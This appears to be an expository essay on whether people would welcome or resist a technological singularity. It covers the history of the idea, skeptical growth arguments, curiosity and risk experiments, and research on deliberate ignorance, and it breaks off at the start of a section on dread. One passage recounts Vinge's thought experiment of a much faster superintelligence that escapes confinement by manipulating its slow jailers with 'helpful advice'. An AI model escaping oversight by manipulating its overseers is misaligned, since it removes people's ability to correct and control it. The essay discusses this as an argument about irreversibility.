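# Whether people would welcome or resist a technological singularity

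## What a singularity is and why attitudes to it matter

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Most people who write about it expect that intelligence to be artificial and to grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers.

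Whether a singularity happens depends partly on people, since the machines would need designers, money, electricity and permission. Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come unless something stops it, and one thing that could is what he calls a motivational defeater, where people or machines do not want a singularity or act to prevent one. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term, thought competition would overcome any such refusal. Their disagreement is a reason to find out who wants a singularity, who does not, and what each group would do about it.

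### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his late friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam did not record how literally von Neumann meant the term, and nothing in the anecdote concerns machines cleverer than people.

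In 1951, Alan Turing considered the possibility of machines more intelligent than people. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his view that even if people could control them by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species ...".

The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism called an intelligence explosion, in which machines design increasingly intelligent machines. If people built a machine more intelligent than any person, it would be better than people at designing machines, because design is an intellectual task. It could then design a machine more intelligent than any that people could have designed, including itself. The second machine could design a still more intelligent third for the same reason, and the process could continue.

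Speed could also compound, as in an illustration Chalmers takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … comes to 4, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would cut the series short, though perhaps only at a level far beyond human capacity.

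Good had mixed feelings from the start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected major advances in medicine every month, but also overpopulation and unemployment. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Good (1965) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper also contains his most famous line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which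 Chalmers omits when quoting the line.

Vinge used the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, and ten years later he turned the idea into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030 (Vinge, 1993). It might come through AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biology. He called his optimism about technology rampant but admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing these events "from one thousand years remove" than from twenty. In 1998 he wrote that superhuman intelligence is a comforting goal when it is a million years away but unsettling in the near future.

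### Why the outcome would be hard to predict

Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, he argued, would bring about a future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

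Any forecast of politics or the economy relies on a rough knowledge of how people think, because so far people have made all the decisions and inventions. Once cleverer minds make those decisions and inventions, forecasters would have to reproduce reasoning that is beyond them. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to feel this problem, because their most careful extrapolations now led, quite soon, to a future they could not picture.

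Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007) gives the strict version of the argument, which is that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one must play at its level. But the argument has a limit, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that it will win.

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity, and 13 did. Vinge noted in his replies that they complained most often about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. His intuition still favoured that claim, but he rested his case on a milder one, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it. In *Singularity*, a post in the discussion that followed,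 Hanson (1998) found little to object to in the milder wording.

Whether people can have good reasons for their attitudes to a singularity depends on which version is right. If nobody could know anything about the aftermath, nobody would have grounds for preferring one way of reaching it to another, and hope and dread would be equally arbitrary. On the milder version, people can know a few things, such as that extinction is possible, and can argue about how likely the different outcomes are.

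### Speed, unpredictability and irreversibility

Writers on the singularity often treat three claims as one: that change speeds up, that nobody can predict the outcome, and that nobody can undo it. Each can be true without the others. Weather a month from now is unpredictable but temporary, for example, and biologists often foresee a species' extinction decades ahead even though it is permanent.

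Some of these claims conflict in their strong forms. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman machines. That person is making the kind of prediction Vinge thought impossible. He is also assuming a steady pace, whereas in Good's loop progress speeds up once machines take over the design work.

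Vinge's argument about confinement supports the claim that nobody could undo a singularity. He asked readers to imagine being under house arrest, with jailers who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over years of his own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The thought experiment assumes that the jailers act on the advice. If the argument holds, people could not count on locking a superintelligence up again after a bad start.

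Two people who oppose a singularity may object to different things. One might dislike the pace but accept the same changes if they took two centuries, while the other might fear a mistake that nobody can correct, and fear it just as much if everyone could see it coming.

### Doubts about the hypothesis

Some philosophers doubt that an intelligence explosion will occur. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then grow rapidly. Machine intelligence would have to multiply by about a thousand to leave people far behind. That would take almost 350 years at 2 percent annual growth, and 20 years even if it doubled every two years.

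Most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom derives it by assuming that intelligence, *I*, grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to *I* and difficulty stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If difficulty instead falls as 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*². The solution is *I*(*t*) = *I*₀/(1 − *kI*₀*t*), which reaches infinity at *t* = 1/(*kI*₀).

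Thorstad answers that research normally gets harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by adding far more people and money. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Mines, factories and power stations also take time to build, and transistors cannot shrink much below their present size.

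Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. This evidence is weak because the Elo scale for chess is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. His argument from scarce ideas is better, though it does not show that an explosion is impossible, and he does not say that it is. He says that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its advocates have mostly extrapolated from past growth. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth made the world's population infinite by 2026, when the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

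In December 2026 the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research there, though none is yet a superintelligence. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* expects a feedback loop to close first in roughly this area, software, where delays are shortest, and last in chip manufacture. This progress does not refute Thorstad's objection, because he accepts that fast growth can happen for a while but doubts that it can last through many rounds of self-improvement. Vinge's window closes in four years.

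### What it means to welcome or resist

An attitude to an uncertain event combines a view of how likely it is with a view of how good it would be. People welcome a singularity if they want it to happen and would give something up to bring it about or speed it up. They tolerate it if they have misgivings or no preference but will make no effort to stop it. They resist it if they accept a loss, such as a lost salary or a longer wait for a cure, to delay or prevent it. Many people ignore it, either because they have never heard of it or because they share Thorstad's doubts.

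Tolerating a singularity and ignoring it look the same from outside, since neither produces any action, but they can quickly lead to different behavior when the news changes. A person who paid no attention because it sounded like science fiction may become an opponent or an enthusiast once she starts to believe it.

What people say about a singularity can also differ from what they would choose for themselves and from what they do. Vinge, for example, said that the nearness of the event made him uneasy. Yet when he imagined a future full of benevolent gods who grant every safe wish, he remarked that one of his own wishes might be to join them. In the same paper he listed research projects, such as better interfaces between people and computers, that he thought would move the world towards the singularity by a route other than pure AI.

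People's stated opinions about a singularity can differ from their behaviour without hypocrisy. An opinion about what humanity should do commits nobody to anything, while a personal choice involves some sacrifice. Thorstad discusses people who consider having their bodies frozen or their brains scanned in the hope that later technology will restore their minds. They pay now, and the company may go out of business before the technology arrives. Signing that contract reveals more about a person's hopes than answering a survey does, but it reveals what she wants for herself, not for everyone else. Behaviour also reflects pressures that have little to do with what people want. A researcher may help to build a system that she fears because she expects a rival to build it anyway.

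All of this would apply to any large and risky technology, but people considering a singularity must also take a position on something whose content they cannot know. Unlike a roulette player, they have no complete list of possible outcomes and no agreed odds. Vinge suspected that they may also lack a way to judge whether those outcomes are good or bad. He expected superhuman minds to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves, and he concluded that their era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate and lasting selves.

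People can still hold views about the parts they do understand. Vinge hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be much safer, even though he did not know where it would end. But when people know this little, they can easily believe what they wish were true. Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. When Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the singularity was both good and very nearly inevitable, Vinge's first impulse was to agree. Then he noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had included the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

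## How curiosity leads people to take risks

Not knowing what a singularity would bring might attract people as well as put them off. People want to know many things that are of no use to them, and in laboratory experiments some have risked pain to find out. Psychologists understand a good deal about why, but it is much harder to tell whether curiosity could make anyone accept a danger to the whole human race, because the experiments involve only small electric shocks and unpleasant noises.

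### The information gap

*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a kind of deprivation, rather like hunger. It starts when a person notices an information gap, the difference between what she knows and what she wants to know. Someone who has watched all but the last ten minutes of a film minds a great deal not knowing how it ends, while someone who has never heard of the film does not mind, despite knowing far less about it.

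Loewenstein thought earlier theories had neglected some obvious features of curiosity. It is intense but short-lived, it makes people impulsive, and the answer often disappoints them. A feeling of deprivation would explain this, since a person who badly wants to end an unpleasant state may act in a hurry and then find that the answer gives her little pleasure. Later experiments support the idea that the state is unpleasant. Van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021), in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, showed people lotteries with varying uncertainty. Greater uncertainty made participants more curious about the outcome but less happy that the lottery would take place.

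Russell Golman and Loewenstein later turned the theory into a mathematical model. Economists usually assume that people care about what happens to them. In this model, people also care about what they believe, and they care more about a belief the more attention they pay to it. In a simple version, each question a person has in mind has an attention weight, *w*, and her uncertainty about the answer lowers her well-being by *w* × *H*. *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer.

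If a person thinks a question has two equally likely answers, her uncertainty *H* is 1, and the open question makes her worse off by its weight *w*. If she is already 90 percent sure of one answer, *H* is about 0.47, and the question bothers her about half as much. Once she learns the answer, *H* falls to zero. A question she has never thought of has no weight, so it doesn't bother her. When somebody raises it, its weight goes up, and she wants the answer until she learns it or forgets the question. The weight depends on how important the question seems, how prominent it is and whether something has just surprised her.

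The model also includes how pleasant each answer would be to believe. If someone expects bad news, her dread can outweigh her curiosity, and she may prefer deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something that is of personal interest and free to learn.

Experiments conflict on how the size of a gap in people's knowledge affects their curiosity. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reviews this research. In some experiments people are most curious when they feel close to the answer, in others when they know a moderate amount, and in others when they know very little. Vinge's claim that nobody could picture the aftermath of a singularity implies an enormous gap, but it does not follow that people would be extremely curious. They may be less curious about a future they cannot imagine than about one they can half imagine.

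### When information is useful

In the usual economic account, which leaves out curiosity, the value of information is how much a person can expect it to improve her choices. Kobayashi and Hsu (2019), in *Common neural code for reward and information value*, tested this account with gambles such as an even chance of winning $9 or losing $6. Participants could pay to learn more about the odds and then change their minds about playing.

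Suppose the information would reveal which of the two outcomes had a two-thirds chance. Without it, a person who maximizes her average winnings accepts the gamble, which is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 6 = $1.50. With it, she accepts if a win is more likely, when the gamble is worth $4, and declines if a loss is more likely, when it is worth −$1. The two findings are equally likely, so she can expect (4 + 0)/2 = $2. The information is therefore worth 50 cents to her, so she should not pay $2 for it.

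If she could lose only $1 instead of $6, she would play whatever she found out, so the information would be worth nothing. By this standard, information is worthless when no possible answer would change what a person does. Non-instrumental information is information of this kind that people want anyway.

The usefulness of information explained much of what Kobayashi and Hsu's participants bought. The rank correlation between the information's standard value and how often they bought it was 0.62. It rose to 0.87 when the researchers also allowed for the pleasure of looking forward to a good result. Participants bought more information than the standard theory recommends, especially when the gamble was attractive. Assuming that people also valued reducing uncertainty, regardless of the stakes, did not improve the predictions. At least in this task, then, people cared what the news was likely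 to be, as Golman and Loewenstein's model allows, and did not simply dislike being uncertain.

Forecasts and safety tests can change a decision to go ahead with a singularity. If nobody could undo that decision, what people learned by going ahead would come too late to change it. So someone who wants a singularity in order to see what happens wants non-instrumental information, though she may also want the cures and wealth that could come with it.

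### Pens that might give a shock

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) reports four experiments that are the best-known evidence that curiosity can lead people into harm. In one, 54 students waited in a laboratory for what they thought was the real study. The researchers showed them ten prank pens, supposedly from an earlier experiment, and said they could click them to pass the time. Some of the pens gave an electric shock.

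Half of the students saw red stickers on the five pens that would shock them and green stickers on the five that would not. The rest saw ten yellow stickers and knew only that some pens had batteries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* reports that students with yellow pens clicked about five, while those with red and green pens clicked about three, one green and two red.

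The two groups differed less in shocks than in clicks. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half of the pens were live, so students who made five clicks on yellow pens would have received about two and a half shocks, compared with two for the students who knew which pens were live. The students who knew also clicked more red pens than green ones. Perhaps they were bored or wanted to know how a shock felt, but they were not trying to find out which pens were live.

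A second experiment deals with part of this problem. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016) reports that students who each had ten pens of every colour clicked more yellow pens than red or green ones. A student who liked shocks should have chosen red, and one who wanted a harmless toy should have chosen green. The yellow pens' only advantage was the chance to find out what they would do.

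Hsee and Ruan then replaced shocks with sounds. Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes how 53 students each saw 48 buttons on a screen that played either fingernails on a chalkboard or, at best, running water. Some students had labels identifying most of the sounds, while others had 44 buttons marked only with a question mark. Students with mostly unidentified sounds pressed about 39 buttons, compared with about 28 for the others. Students who pressed more buttons felt worse afterwards, as did those who faced more uncertainty.

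In the remaining experiment, online participants could click on blurred pictures to reveal cockroaches, centipedes and other insects. Uncertainty again led to more clicks and worse moods. But when participants first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they clicked less and ended up happier. The urge to look seems to depend partly on not thinking ahead, which would fit Loewenstein's link between curiosity and impulsiveness.

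Other experiments with shocks suggest that uncertainty is only part of the reason people shock themselves. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, left 70 people alone for 15 minutes with instructions to entertain themselves with their thoughts. Participants could also press four buttons. One repeated a slightly painful shock that they already knew, and the others gave a weaker shock, a stronger shock and a shock of random strength. Sixty-two participants shocked themselves at least once. The median participant pressed the random button twice and the weak button three times, although the random button should have been the favourite if uncertainty were the attraction.

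After four such experiments, with 254 participants in all, Eder and colleagues still thought curiosity was an important motive. People seemed curious about the shocks and their own reactions to them. One way to reconcile this with the pen results is that a yellow pen's outcome is fixed, so one click reveals it. The random button can give a different shock every time, so pressing it doesn't show what it will do next.

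Boredom also played a part, since participants who found the wait more boring tended to press more. Boredom cannot easily explain the difference between Hsee and Ruan's groups, because they all had the same dull wait, but it may explain why participants clicked the prank pens at all.

### Risking a shock to learn a magic trick

In the pen experiments, the shock was part of what participants were curious about. *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would risk a shock to learn something unrelated to it. Participants watched a short film of a magic trick and rated how curious they were to know the secret. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of winning a gamble, from one in six to five in six. If they accepted and won, they might learn the secret. If they accepted and lost, they could expect an electric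 shock at the end of the session. Anyone who declined got neither. In other rounds the prize was food, and participants had come to the laboratory hungry.

The threat of a shock was concrete because the researchers adjusted its strength for each person, demonstrated it beforehand and kept the electrodes on throughout. In the first experiment, 32 participants accepted fewer gambles as the chance of a shock rose, but at any given chance they accepted more often when they were more curious. A one-unit rise in rated curiosity, as the researchers scaled it, multiplied the odds of accepting by about 3.2. A person who would otherwise have accepted half the time would accept about three times in four. The figure for wanting the food was almost the same, 3.1.

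Lau and colleagues also tested whether curiosity made people feel luckier, by asking another 29 people to estimate their chance of winning each gamble before they decided whether to take it. Participants again accepted more gambles when they were curious, but they understood the risk about as well. Their estimates did not noticeably change, and the data favoured, by roughly 175 to 1, a model in which curiosity had no effect on the estimates.

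Even when participants were curious, a high chance of a shock put them off. The researchers found no evidence that the effect of curiosity depended on how large that chance was. Participants seemed to weigh their curiosity against the risk, and a large enough risk could outweigh it.

The researchers then repeated the task with 61 people in a brain scanner. About half saw magic tricks and the others saw trivia questions. Lau and colleagues focused on the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that responds to rewards such as food and money. The lower part of the striatum was more active as people saw the trick, question or food if they went on to accept the gamble, and the activity extended into the upper part as they decided. The pattern was similar for curiosity and hunger, though in the scanner the desire for food was more closely linked to accepting the gamble than curiosity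 was.

FitzGibbon and colleagues explain the similarity using addiction research, which distinguishes wanting something from liking it. An addict can want a drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it. They suggest that a person can likewise feel a strong pull towards an answer she does not expect to enjoy. If they are right, the pull should be strongest when the answer is available at once. They cite experiments by Kruger and Evans in which people were more willing to seek unpleasant information when they would get it immediately, and when it was for themselves rather than someone else.

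### Grim pictures and missed winnings

People seek out some information even though it is unpleasant in itself. In *Choosing the negative*, Oosterwijk (2017) let participants choose which of two small pictures to enlarge. Across several conditions, they chose pictures of open wounds, war scenes and natural threats over neutral or pleasant ones at least 30 percent of the time.

Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, scanned people's brains as they chose whether to look at grim pictures. Participants first read a description of each picture, such as a soldier kicking a civilian in the head. One group of 27 chose whether to see each picture, and they chose to see 80.6 percent of the grim ones and 94.8 percent of the pleasant ones. Another 27 people read the same descriptions but had to accept somebody else's choices. The striatum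 was more active when people chose a grim picture than when they had one imposed on them, and this difference was larger for grim pictures than for pleasant ones.

The 80.6 percent probably overstates how often people in general would look. The researchers paired participants with someone in the other group only if they had chosen to see pictures in at least 40 percent of the rounds, which excluded the most reluctant viewers. Participants said that curiosity guided them more when the pictures were grim, and it weakened their aversion to those pictures, but they still chose pleasant ones more often.

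People will also seek out information that is likely to make them feel regret. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) studied curiosity about what might have been, using a game in which 38 participants, nearly all undergraduates, inflated a balloon on a screen. A bigger balloon earned more points, but past a random limit it burst and earned nothing. After each round, participants could see the limit if they were willing to wait up to six seconds. When the balloon had not burst, those who looked almost always learned that they could have won more.

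They asked to see it in 52 percent of the rounds they had won, compared with 40 percent of those they had lost. On average, they felt slightly worse after looking and slightly better after not looking, a difference of about 0.9 points on a scale from −10 to 10. They looked less often when the wait was longer. Part of the striatum was again more active when they decided to look, though which part varied between comparisons.

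The more participants learned they had missed in one round, the more they inflated the next balloon, even though each limit was random. Curiosity led to risk indirectly here, since looking carried no risk but what participants saw led them to take a larger risk afterwards. They may, however, have thought the information was useful. A player who saw many limits might have hoped to learn how large the balloons usually grew, and Lau, Sakaki and colleagues suggest that some wanted to check whether their choices had been reasonable.

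Participants were also no more likely to look at the limit after winning with a small balloon than with a large one, even though the limit was more uncertain for small balloons. This doesn't fit well with a theory in which a bigger gap in knowledge always means more curiosity. The number of points at stake predicted their choices better than uncertainty did.

The main evidence in these studies is what people chose. The scans are weaker evidence because the striatum is active in many situations. Its activity does not show what a person is feeling, and Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues warn against inferring feelings from it.

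### How far to trust the experiments

Most of these experiments involved a few dozen people, many of them students. Small samples make it hard to estimate an effect precisely, and students may be more adventurous than other adults. Yagi and colleagues (2023) somewhat ease the second concern. They found that uncertainty draws both older and younger adults to unpleasant information, even though older people score lower on some personality traits linked with seeking information.

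The laboratory setting is a bigger concern, because a student there can assume that nobody will let her come to serious harm. Hsee and Ruan also told their students that they could click the pens. A stranger who found a box of pens marked "some of these will electrocute you" might leave it alone. The harms were also mild and brief. FitzGibbon and colleagues do mention a more serious risk outside the laboratory, which is that curious people are more likely to start smoking. But a first cigarette does little damage, and a smoker can stop.

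Another experiment on curiosity shows how easily such findings can go wrong. Curious participants were reportedly more likely to choose an indulgent gym over an ordinary one, which suggested that curiosity about one thing made them want other rewards. In *Data Replicada #4*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020) noticed that the original survey had told participants in the curious group to choose in an exploratory state of mind. The indulgent gym had unusual features such as a Scandinavian sauna, so the instructions in effect encouraged them to choose it.

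Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with 3,007 people, about fifteen times as many as the original. Half read the original instructions and half read neutral ones. The effect appeared only with the original instructions, although the researchers made people curious in both versions. More people dropped out of the curious groups than out of the others, so the comparison is not perfect, but the instructions are the most likely explanation.

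This counts against the broader idea that a curious person becomes generally reckless or self-indulgent, but it does not refute Hsee and Ruan's work or either of the studies led by Lau, all of which tested whether people take risks to satisfy the curiosity they are feeling. A society full of people curious about space or the brain need not be any keener on a singularity.

### From a small shock to a singularity

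In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, Hsee asked whether people study how to alter the human genome or build new weapons partly out of curiosity, without enough attention to the risks. None of the four experiments tested this. The laboratory findings would apply to a singularity only if several other things were also true.

To accept the same chance of a worse harm, people would have to be proportionally more curious. Let *C* be how good learning the answer would be for someone, *L* how bad the harm would be for her, and *q* the chance of harm. As in the magic-trick gamble, she gets the answer only if she escapes the harm. She should accept if (1 − *q*)*C* is greater than *qL*, so the highest risk worth taking is *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a shock is as bad as the secret of the trick is good, she should accept any risk up to one half. If the harm becomes a thousand times worse while her curiosity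 stays the same, the limit falls to about one in a thousand.

Her curiosity might be stronger, because a superintelligence could answer questions that matter far more to her than a magic trick. She might also fail to feel how large the harm is. Lau and colleagues let participants feel the shock in advance, but nobody can experience extinction before deciding whether to risk it. If people underrate dangers they cannot picture, the experiments could understate how much people would risk.

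To welcome a singularity out of curiosity, a person would also have to expect to learn the answers to her questions. A student who clicks an electrified pen finds out what it does, but extinction would leave most of a person's questions about the future permanently unanswered. In this respect, curiosity about the future is a reason for caution. It favours haste only if she thinks she would miss the answers by waiting, for instance because she expects to die first.

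Curiosity seems to be strongest when a person can have the answer at once, and Hsee and Ruan's insect experiment suggests that it weakens when people stop to imagine the consequences. A singularity would follow years of planning, investment and public argument, which would give people plenty of time to reconsider. If anyone had to make a single decision about whether to go ahead, impulsive curiosity would probably have little influence on it.

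People may instead face the decision as a long series of small ones, such as whether to run one more test or make a system slightly more capable. Each offers a quick answer at a small apparent risk. FitzGibbon and colleagues point out that a meal ends hunger, whereas an answer can reveal new gaps and lead to more questions. Such a series would resemble the shock pens much more closely than a single leap would. It would lead to disaster only if the danger built up without anyone noticing in time, whereas a student who dislikes the first shock can put the pen down.

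Finally, people would have to be as willing to risk harm to others as to themselves. In all of these experiments, the curious person was the only one at risk. Some people might be more careful if a stranger were going to get the shock, and others might be less careful, but the experiments don't show how many would do either.

When a group shares a risk, its members' average behavior is not enough to show whether the group is safe. In an earlier study that Eder and colleagues describe, 55 undergraduates could give themselves shocks while sitting alone with their thoughts. More than half gave themselves none, while one student pressed the button 190 times. Nobody else felt those shocks, but if each press had shocked the whole group, the majority's restraint would not have protected them.

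## Why people hold back from the unknown

Many people would rather not find things out, even when the answer is free and matters to them. People also fear some technologies far out of proportion to the deaths they cause, and they often prefer what they already have. Someone who avoids hearing about the possible dangers of a singularity may do nothing about them, while someone who dreads a singularity may try to stop it.

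### Choosing not to know

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, let scientists sequence his genome but asked them not to tell him whether he carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) gives this as an example of deliberate ignorance.

To find out how common such choices are, the two psychologists had interviewers visit 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. The interviewers filled quotas for age, sex, region and size of settlement, so these were not probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The table shows the percentage who did not want to know the answer to each question.

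| Would you want to know … | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| what your partner will die of? | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| when you will die? | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| what you will die of? | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| the result of a football match you are watching on video? | 76.9 | 70.4 |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6 | 69.2 |
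| whether there is life after death? | 56.9 | 44.6 |
| whether the sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6 | 54.3 |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3 | 34.7 |

Between 86 and 90 percent of Germans did not want to know about the bad events, and between 40 and 77 percent did not want to know about the other events. Only about 1 percent wanted every answer. The question about life after death is the closest to what people might hope to ask a superintelligence, and more than half of the Germans did not want it answered.

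People may not mean what they tell an interviewer, but researchers can check their answers about whether they would want to know their child's sex before birth. Among 210 pregnant women at a Dutch clinic, 31 percent did not want to know, and neither did 42 percent of parents waiting for an ultrasound scan in Boston. Both figures are close to those in the survey.

In 1991, the authorities opened the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and people could read what informers had reported about them. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2024), in *Uncertainty about paternity*, cite an estimate that about 40 percent of adult citizens believed the Stasi had kept a file on them, and that more than half of those never read it. In interviews, some said they feared learning that a friend, colleague or relative had spied on them.

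### The regret theory

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero attribute deliberate ignorance to the regret people expect to feel. Suppose a woman of 50 could learn today when she will die. In their theory, each possible answer has a score for how much knowing it would change her satisfaction with life. The score is the benefits of knowing, such as being able to plan, minus the drawbacks, such as living in dread. Staying ignorant scores 0. Learning that she will die young might score −50, that she will live an average span 0, and that she will live long +20.

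Her regret is the gap between what she gets and what the other choice would have given her. If she asks and the news is bad, her regret is 50. If she does not ask and the news would have been good, it is 20. The theory assumes that she picks the option with the smaller maximum regret (the minimax regret rule), so she does not ask. The same calculation applies to a football match or a Christmas present, except that the harm in knowing is the lost suspense.

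This rule ignores probability. If the woman had a 10 percent chance of dying young and a 50 percent chance of living long, asking would be worth 0.1 × (−50) + 0.5 × 20 = +5 on average, and someone who went by averages would ask. Under minimax regret she refuses, and she would still refuse if her chance of dying young were one in a thousand. People can use the rule when nobody knows the odds, as with a singularity, but they give an unlikely disaster as much weight as a likely one.

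If people avoid knowledge because they fear regret, they should also avoid gambles. In the survey, people chose between a 50% chance of winning €100 and a guaranteed sum. Someone who takes a guaranteed €40 gives up €10 on average, but never learns whether she would have won, because the lottery isn't played. On all ten questions, people who avoided risk were more likely to choose ignorance than people who sought risk, by 4 percentage points on average.

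People who buy insurance similarly accept a small certain loss to avoid the regret of an uninsured disaster. The researchers compared buyers and non-buyers of four kinds of optional insurance on each of the ten questions. Buyers were more likely to choose ignorance in 33 of the 40 comparisons. The average gap ranged from 1.8 points for life insurance to 4.1 for household insurance.

These differences fit the theory but are small, and the 40 comparisons are not independent because the same people answered every question. The researchers also did not ask how much regret people expected to feel, so they did not test the theory's central step.

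Regret also depends on what people will find out afterwards. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero describe experiments in which 70 percent of participants chose the safer of two gambles when they would learn only the safer one's result. When they would learn only the riskier one's result, 60 percent chose the riskier gamble. By the same logic, a society that turned down a singularity would never see what it had missed, and so would have little to regret, unless another country went ahead and prospered.

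### When people look and when they look away

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which students clicked on pens that might shock them and gambled to learn the secret of a magic trick. One difference is how long the harm lasts. A shock is over in a moment, and the secret of a trick hurts nobody, but a person who learns the date of her death has to live with that knowledge.

People also seem to avoid information more when the stakes are higher. Scientific American's *Why Do People Avoid Facts That Could Help Them?* describes an experiment in which participants gave up part of their earnings to avoid the result of a test for a treatable sexually transmitted disease. They avoided it more when the symptoms were worse. In another experiment, people who had heard that others rated them less attractive paid not to learn their exact rank.

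People sometimes avoid information even when they could act on it. Nobody can change the date of a death that is certain, but the disease in the experiment was treatable, and participants still paid not to know. Scientific American reports that only 7 percent of people at high risk of Huntington's disease take the genetic test, although the result could help them manage their symptoms. That figure may depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite a Canadian study in which only about 10 percent of adults with a family history turned down an earlier test.

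People are more tempted by an answer they can get immediately, as in Kruger and Evans's experiments, but they seem less willing to find out about an event that is near. In the German and Spanish survey, 87.3 percent of people aged 18 to 35 did not want to know when their partner would die, compared with 92.3 percent of those over 50, although older people differ from younger ones in many other ways. An instant answer about a distant event may therefore be the most tempting.

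The paternity study has a similar problem. Only 4 percent of fathers had ordered a DNA test to check that a child was theirs, while 38 percent of childless men in Germany and 33 percent in Spain said they would. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had predicted this difference because a father is closer to the regret a test might bring. But the childless men were only imagining a test, and had no partner who might be offended by it.

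Because these studies differ in several respects, comparing them can only suggest which conditions matter. Bad news about a singularity would combine most of the conditions under which people avoid information, since the stakes are enormous, the worry could last for years, and an ordinary person can do little about it. But refusing to hear a forecast is different from opposing the event. Deliberate ignorance would lead more people to ignore a singularity and leave the decision to those willing to think about it.

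### Dread and the unknown

Experts often judge a technology's risk by estimating how many people it will kill. Other people judge it differently, and in the 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began to study how. Slovic summarized the research in *Perception of risk* (1987), arguing that well-meant policies may fail if regulators do not understand how the public thinks about risk.

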